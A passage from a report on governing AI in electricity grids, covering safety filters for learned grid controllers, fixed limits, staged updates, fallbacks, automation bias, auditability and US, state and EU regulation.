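If L is at or below a threshold, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the filter replaces it. Malik's main text describes a search for the safe action closest to the proposed one. His appendix gives a simpler rule, in which the threshold is 0.98 and the filter does nothing when an action fails the test.

He compared several versions on the small grid, in runs of up to 200 steps. A dash marks a combination for which he gives no result:

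| Version | Steps survived, normal | Highest loading, normal | Steps survived, line lost | Highest loading, line lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned program, no filter | 164 | 0.92 | 50 | 1.21 |
| Random actions with filter | 102 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Learned program with filter | 188 | 0.89 | 158 | 1.14 |
| Two-level learned program with filter | – | – | 200 | 0.85 |

Safety rules alone did worst under normal conditions because they work as a filter, which can block harmful actions but can't generate useful ones. Adding the filter to the learned program helped in both tests and tripled the survival time after a line loss.

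The highest loading after a line loss still averaged 14 percent above the limit, although Malik describes the filter as a hard guarantee. Losing a line can overload its neighbours before the program acts, and blocking the program's actions doesn't remove that overload. The rule in the appendix could even prolong it. Suppose a line is at 114 percent of its limit and the program proposes an action that would bring it down to 105 percent. Because 105 is above the threshold, the filter rejects the action and leaves the line at 114. A better rule would also accept any action that reduces the worst overload.

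The two-level program did best. Its filter blocked an action once every four runs on average, compared with about 24 times a run for the simpler program's filter. Malik did not test how the two-level program handles a line loss without a filter, so his results don't show how much the filter contributed.

The tests also didn't cover errors in the simulation. The filter and the test grid used the same simulator, so the filter always had the right physics. On a real grid, a threshold of 0.98 leaves room for the simulation to underestimate a flow by about 2 percent. To allow for a 5 percent error, the threshold would have to be about 0.95. The filter would then reject some safe actions, and on a busy afternoon it might reject nearly all of them.

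A lower threshold only protects against small errors. If the simulation includes a line that is out of service, the predicted flows can be wrong everywhere, and the filter may approve a harmful action or block a helpful one. On the day of the 2003 blackout, for example, the regional coordinator's state estimator did not include the outage of a high-voltage line. Staff can catch many such errors by comparing each prediction with the flows that meters record a few minutes later, and can switch to manual control if the two differ too much.

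Malik's filter also looks only one step ahead. An action may pass the test at 5 p.m. and still leave a line overloaded at 5:30, once people have come home and started cooking. Malik suggests longer simulations as future work, but these would take more computing time and depend on a demand forecast, which could be wrong.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit needs no prediction. For example, an engineer might let a fleet of home batteries change its total output by no more than 50 MW a minute. If a software fault sent a full-discharge command to a fleet the size of California's, the change would take almost 11 minutes, giving the system operator time to reduce other generation.

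The evidence for such limits comes mainly from simulations. In the Beer Game, a spending limit helped the most erratic language model far more than the steadiest, which suggests that limits help most when a controller makes large mistakes. Narrower choices also made performance more stable in RAND's simulated electricity market, but it was mediocre.

The main drawback of a limit is that it also blocks large actions the grid needs. If a 1,000 MW power station fails, the batteries could replace half its output within about a second, but under the limit they would add only 50 MW in the first minute. Engineers can write an exception for responses that push the frequency back towards normal, as long as each battery measures the frequency itself.

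Car chargers that each stay within their own limit can still add too much demand together. A limit on their total demand only works if some organisation knows the total and can enforce the limit. The limit should also be separate from the software it restrains, because an update that contains both could break both. Railways and traffic signals already follow this principle, with interlockings and conflict monitors that work independently of the scheduling software.

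### Staged updates

Releasing an update to a few sites first, as CrowdStrike now does, only helps if the fault shows itself before the next stage. If a fault has a probability q of appearing at any one site on any one day, the chance of seeing it at least once at n sites in d days is:

1 − (1 − q)^(n × d)

If q is 1 in 1,000, a trial at 10 sites for 30 days has a 26 percent chance of revealing the fault. With 100 sites, the chance rises to 95 percent.

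The formula treats every day at every site as a separate chance, which is too optimistic when all the sites have the same mild weather. Operators can spread the first stage across different climates and run the new model on records of past heatwaves and holidays. They can also run it alongside the old one for a season without acting on its output. This works well for forecasts but less well for controllers, because a controller's actions would have changed what happened next.

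Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw is risky, because attackers may exploit the flaw at sites that don't have the update yet. An operator might therefore want to roll out security updates faster than changes to a model's behaviour. But CrowdStrike's faulty file was a routine security update, so even fast-tracked updates need to go to a few sites first.

Staff also need a way to reverse a faulty update. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Devices in homes and substations can avoid this problem if they keep the previous software version in memory and return to it automatically when the new one fails to start.

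### Independent backup models

A second forecasting model is most useful when its forecast differs from the first, since staff then know that at least one is wrong. They have to decide how large a difference is worth investigating. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW and the correlation between them is 0.5. The difference between the two forecasts then has the same standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and staff investigate every hour in which the forecasts differ by more than 600 MW, they will have about one false alarm a day and may start ignoring them. With a 900 MW threshold, they will have about 24 a year.

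No threshold reveals an error that both models share, such as one caused by a bad weather forecast. When the forecasts differ, staff may not be able to tell which is right. If one model forecasts 28,000 MW and the other 30,000 MW, the cautious choice is to prepare for the higher figure, which may mean paying to start a coal plant that turns out not to be needed. An operator also has to keep the second model up to date and employ people who still understand it. Those costs make it tempting to retire an old model once the new one has had a few good years, when staff have the least reason to expect a failure.

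### Fallbacks that suit a network

A fallback can be safe for one device and harmful when many use it at once. A single driverless car that stops when its software is unsure is usually just a nuisance, but hundreds can block ambulances. The same problem affects other devices:

| Device | Simple fallback | If many use it at once | Better fallback for a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Stop and wait for help | Blocked roads and a long queue for remote assistance | Leave the traffic lane first, without outside help |
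| Car charger | Start charging immediately | Sudden rise in demand | Keep to the last schedule, then start at a random time |
| Data centre | Switch to backup power | Sudden fall in demand | Stay connected through brief dips, and return in stages |
| Traffic signal | Use a fixed-time plan | Longer queues | Use fixed-time plans that engineers coordinated in advance |

If 200,000 chargers lost contact with their aggregator and each waited a random time of up to two hours before charging, demand would rise by about 12 MW a minute instead of jumping by 1,400 MW at once. Some drivers would have less charge in the morning, so the charger needs an override button.

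The right fallback also depends on what has failed. A taxi that loses its mobile connection can still use its cameras and lidar to drive to the kerb, but if it loses those sensors, it should probably stop where it is, because moving could injure someone.

A grid has no option to stop, so its fallbacks have to keep it running. If the dispatch software fails, power stations can hold their last instructed output for a while, with governors and reserves covering small changes. If demand is rising by 2,000 MW an hour and the grid has 1,500 MW in reserve, the old instructions work for at most 45 minutes. The operator also needs some of that reserve in case a generator fails, so staff have to start taking over much sooner.

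### Why people may be unable to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which are usually the hardest. People also have to monitor the automation, but most start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

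The first obstacle to human takeover is time, because people have to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response before they can act. In a hypothetical example, an overloaded line will trip in ten minutes. An operator who has been running the grid all day takes two minutes to notice the problem, three to understand it and four to choose and carry out a switching action, for a total of nine. An operator who has been watching software run the grid may need seven minutes to understand the problem instead of three, because they first have to work out how the software has changed the connections at each substation. The response would then take 13 minutes, and the line would trip before it was finished.

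This is also a reason to give operators AI advice. ERCOT expects machine-learning tools to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. The advice saves time only if operators can check it faster than they could find an answer themselves.

Operators also get less practice when software handles most problems. Suppose a control room has 100 overloads a year and ten operators, so each operator handles about ten. If software handles 95 of them, each operator gets one every two years, and it is likely to be one of the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in. Simulator sessions and shifts in which staff run the system by hand can replace some of the lost experience. Both cost money, and the manual shifts give up some of the software's benefit.

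People may also trust the software too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Many also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. Trained grid operators would probably do better than students, but they will also use their tools for years, and every correct suggestion gives them more reason to stop checking.

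A control room can measure this by including wrong suggestions in simulator exercises and counting how many its staff catch. It can also ask staff to write down their own answer before they see the computer's. That keeps their judgement independent but uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

The last obstacle is a shortage of people. If a control room that once needed six operators now has two supervisors, each has to do the work of three when the software fails. Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout. A company that wants people as its backup therefore needs enough staff for the largest failure it intends to survive, and paying them may use up much of the saving that justified the automation.

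### Reconstructing what an AI system did

An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done. This was one person's judgement, not a survey result, but the same concern comes up in computer security.

In an illustrative example from a Utility Dive article, a security monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool reduces them to 500 for staff to examine. An auditor may ask why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and whether the utility can show that this was appropriate under NERC's standard for monitoring internal networks. According to the article, most utilities could not show this.

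Records of all 10,000 events would be easy to store, since at ten kilobytes each they would take up only 100 megabytes a day. Staff also have to check the records, but a small daily sample is enough to measure the tool's reliability over time. If 1 in 1,000 dismissals is wrong and staff check 50 a day, they have only a 5 percent chance of finding a mistake on any given day, but about a 95 percent chance within two months.

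Explaining why a model made a decision is harder. Engineers can often rerun the model if they have the exact inputs, the version and any random settings, and then change one input at a time to see which ones affect the result. With an online language model, they also need the documents it retrieved, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone investigates. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute, because it may not match how the model produced the answer.

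### NERC's standards

In the United States, companies that run or use the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's reliability standards, which FERC can enforce. The standards mostly set duties and leave the choice of software to the company. For example, transmission operators must assess at least every 30 minutes whether the grid is within its limits and could survive the next failure, and must staff their real-time operating positions with certified people. A company could use a learned system to help with the assessment, but it probably couldn't replace the certified staff with that system.

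It is unsettled whether a company faces the same penalty when AI causes a violation as when a person does, according to a legal summary from Mondaq (2026). Even unintentional violations can be expensive. When NERC sets a penalty, it considers whether the company reported the problem, cooperated with investigators and had a compliance programme. Because NERC's standards apply to the company rather than its software, blaming the model would probably be a weak defence.

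NERC's cybersecurity standards affect AI more directly. Three of them cover the electronic boundary around control systems, the security of the systems inside it and changes to their configuration. Mondaq says these duties may be hard to meet when a model changes often or runs with little human oversight. For instance, a utility that retrains a model every night may have to decide whether each new version needs the same authorisation and testing as any other change.

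The standards generally don't cover local distribution grids or the companies that control home batteries and car chargers, so some of the largest groups of identical devices fall outside them. They also do little about the risk of many utilities depending on the same model. A utility has to consider the risks from its own suppliers, but no standard requires anyone to check how many other utilities use the same supplier.

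NERC's transmission planning standard already requires planners to study extreme events, such as a successful cyberattack or the closure of nuclear plants because of a problem at others of similar design. A forecasting model that fails at several utilities on the same day would be comparable. If a study shows that an extreme event could cause a cascade, planners must evaluate possible remedies, but the standard doesn't require them to adopt any.

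Market rules come closer to dealing with shared models. Mondaq warns that power generators could be accused of tacit collusion if similar AI models lead them to make similar bids, even if they never intended to coordinate. But rules against collusion protect prices, and a regulator enforcing them might not notice a shared weakness in forecasting.

### State inquiries

State commissions regulate the utilities that serve homes and businesses, and some, starting with Arizona's, have begun asking how those utilities use AI. On 24 March 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry into using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry is therefore partly meant to encourage the technology. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities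 Will Need To Prove* (2026) reports that the inquiry directs electric and gas utilities and the larger water companies to describe their use of AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The commission also planned a workshop with outside experts. The inquiry collects information and sets no limits on what utilities may do.

New York went further on 17 September 2026, when its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for managing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. After that, utilities must report twice a year, and the commission will use the results to decide what further regulation is needed, WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities'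 use of AI* (2026) reports.

The commission's concerns include false answers, biased results, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which roughly means a system works until conditions change and then fails badly. The commission also acknowledges that AI may already benefit customers. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding faulty equipment before it affects anyone.

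The order defines AI much as federal law does, so it may also cover conventional optimisers. A broad definition makes it harder for a utility to leave an important system out of its inventory by calling it something else, but the inventories could become long lists in which a chatbot and a dispatch program look equally important.

Connecticut may follow. In October 2026, its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to review how utilities use AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each AI system, including how closely people oversee it and which outside suppliers are involved.

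That last item could help reveal shared dependence. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators are worried about increasing reliance on AI, but several utilities relying on the same AI is a separate problem. To find it, a commission would need to know the supplier, model version, cloud host and main data sources for each use, and then compare utilities. For example, five utilities might each report one forecasting tool that looks harmless by itself, but together the reports might show that all five tools run the same model. A supplier's customers may also be spread across many states, so commissions would have to compare their results with each other.

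### Joint guidance on industrial control

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as switches, pumps and turbines.

The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it is clearly needed, test it, assign responsibility for it, and keep people and safe fallbacks in place. It casts doubt on letting large language models make safety decisions. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, much as Bainbridge did four decades earlier.

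The guidance is not binding. It encourages operators to ask suppliers whether their products contain AI, which would help each operator find dependencies it didn't know about. It doesn't assign any agency to count how many operators depend on the same supplier.

A US executive order from June 2026 could fill a small part of that gap. Mondaq reports that the order directs federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity information that operators of critical infrastructure can use. If one utility found a flaw in a widely used model, others could learn of it before they had the same failure. But utilities would have to report such flaws, and an ordinary forecasting error may not count as a cybersecurity problem.

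### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these because it will set binding requirements for AI itself. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of electricity, gas, heating and water. Companies that sell such systems will have to manage their risks, test them for accuracy and robustness, and design them to log events automatically and allow human oversight. Companies that use them will have to assign trained staff to that oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

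These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in this category, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Much depends on what counts as a safety component. A learned controller that disconnects overloaded lines probably would. A demand forecast is less clear, because it is normally used to schedule power plants cheaply, but a large error could leave customers without power. Software that follows only rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so Germany's 50.2-hertz rule for solar panels and the counting rule that disconnected data centres in Virginia would both have fallen outside it.

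The Act does not deal directly with the risk of many operators depending on the same model. A model that fifty utilities use has to meet the same requirements as a model that one uses, even though its failure would do much more damage. Suppliers will have to report serious incidents, including major disruption to critical infrastructure, but only after they happen. Regulators elsewhere have occasionally acted on a whole industry at once, but also after a failure, as when China suspended new permits for driverless cars.

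### The case against stricter limits

Companies and others who want faster adoption argue that caution has drawbacks too. CSIS, which supports both wider use and safeguards, puts the cost of congested power lines in the United States at more than $20 billion a year, much of it because operators must run expensive power stations when lines can't carry enough cheap power. Better estimates of what each line can carry would reduce that cost. New power projects typically wait about five years for a grid connection, and AI could speed up the studies they need. Service interruptions have become more frequent over the past decade, so keeping today's methods also carries risk.

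This argument has some merit, because the people and conventional software that AI would assist also make mistakes, and a rule that delays a better forecast may cause a shortage that the forecast would have prevented. Companies that operate in several states also face a growing number of different laws. Mondaq describes these as a fragmented set of competing standards, which can create a lot of legal work for a company without necessarily making its software safer.

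Rules may not be the main reason for slow adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan, which CSIS quotes, attributes it to complex regulation, distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. More detailed rules could reduce the last two problems. CSIS recommends common federal standards for testing AI on the grid, so that utilities and regulators can judge a tool by the same evidence.

Many projects also fail for reasons unrelated to regulators. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to help utilities prepare for AI, cites data from across the economy in which 95 percent of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments. It attributes most failures to a mismatch between business needs and what the organisation can do. The figure is not specific to utilities, but it suggests that looser rules alone would not make many of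 these projects succeed.

A rule's drawbacks depend on which uses of AI it covers. Strict limits on AI for planning or inspections could delay useful tools whose mistakes staff usually have time to correct. Limits on AI switching high-voltage lines without human approval would disrupt little for now, because no utility is publicly known to let a learned system do this.
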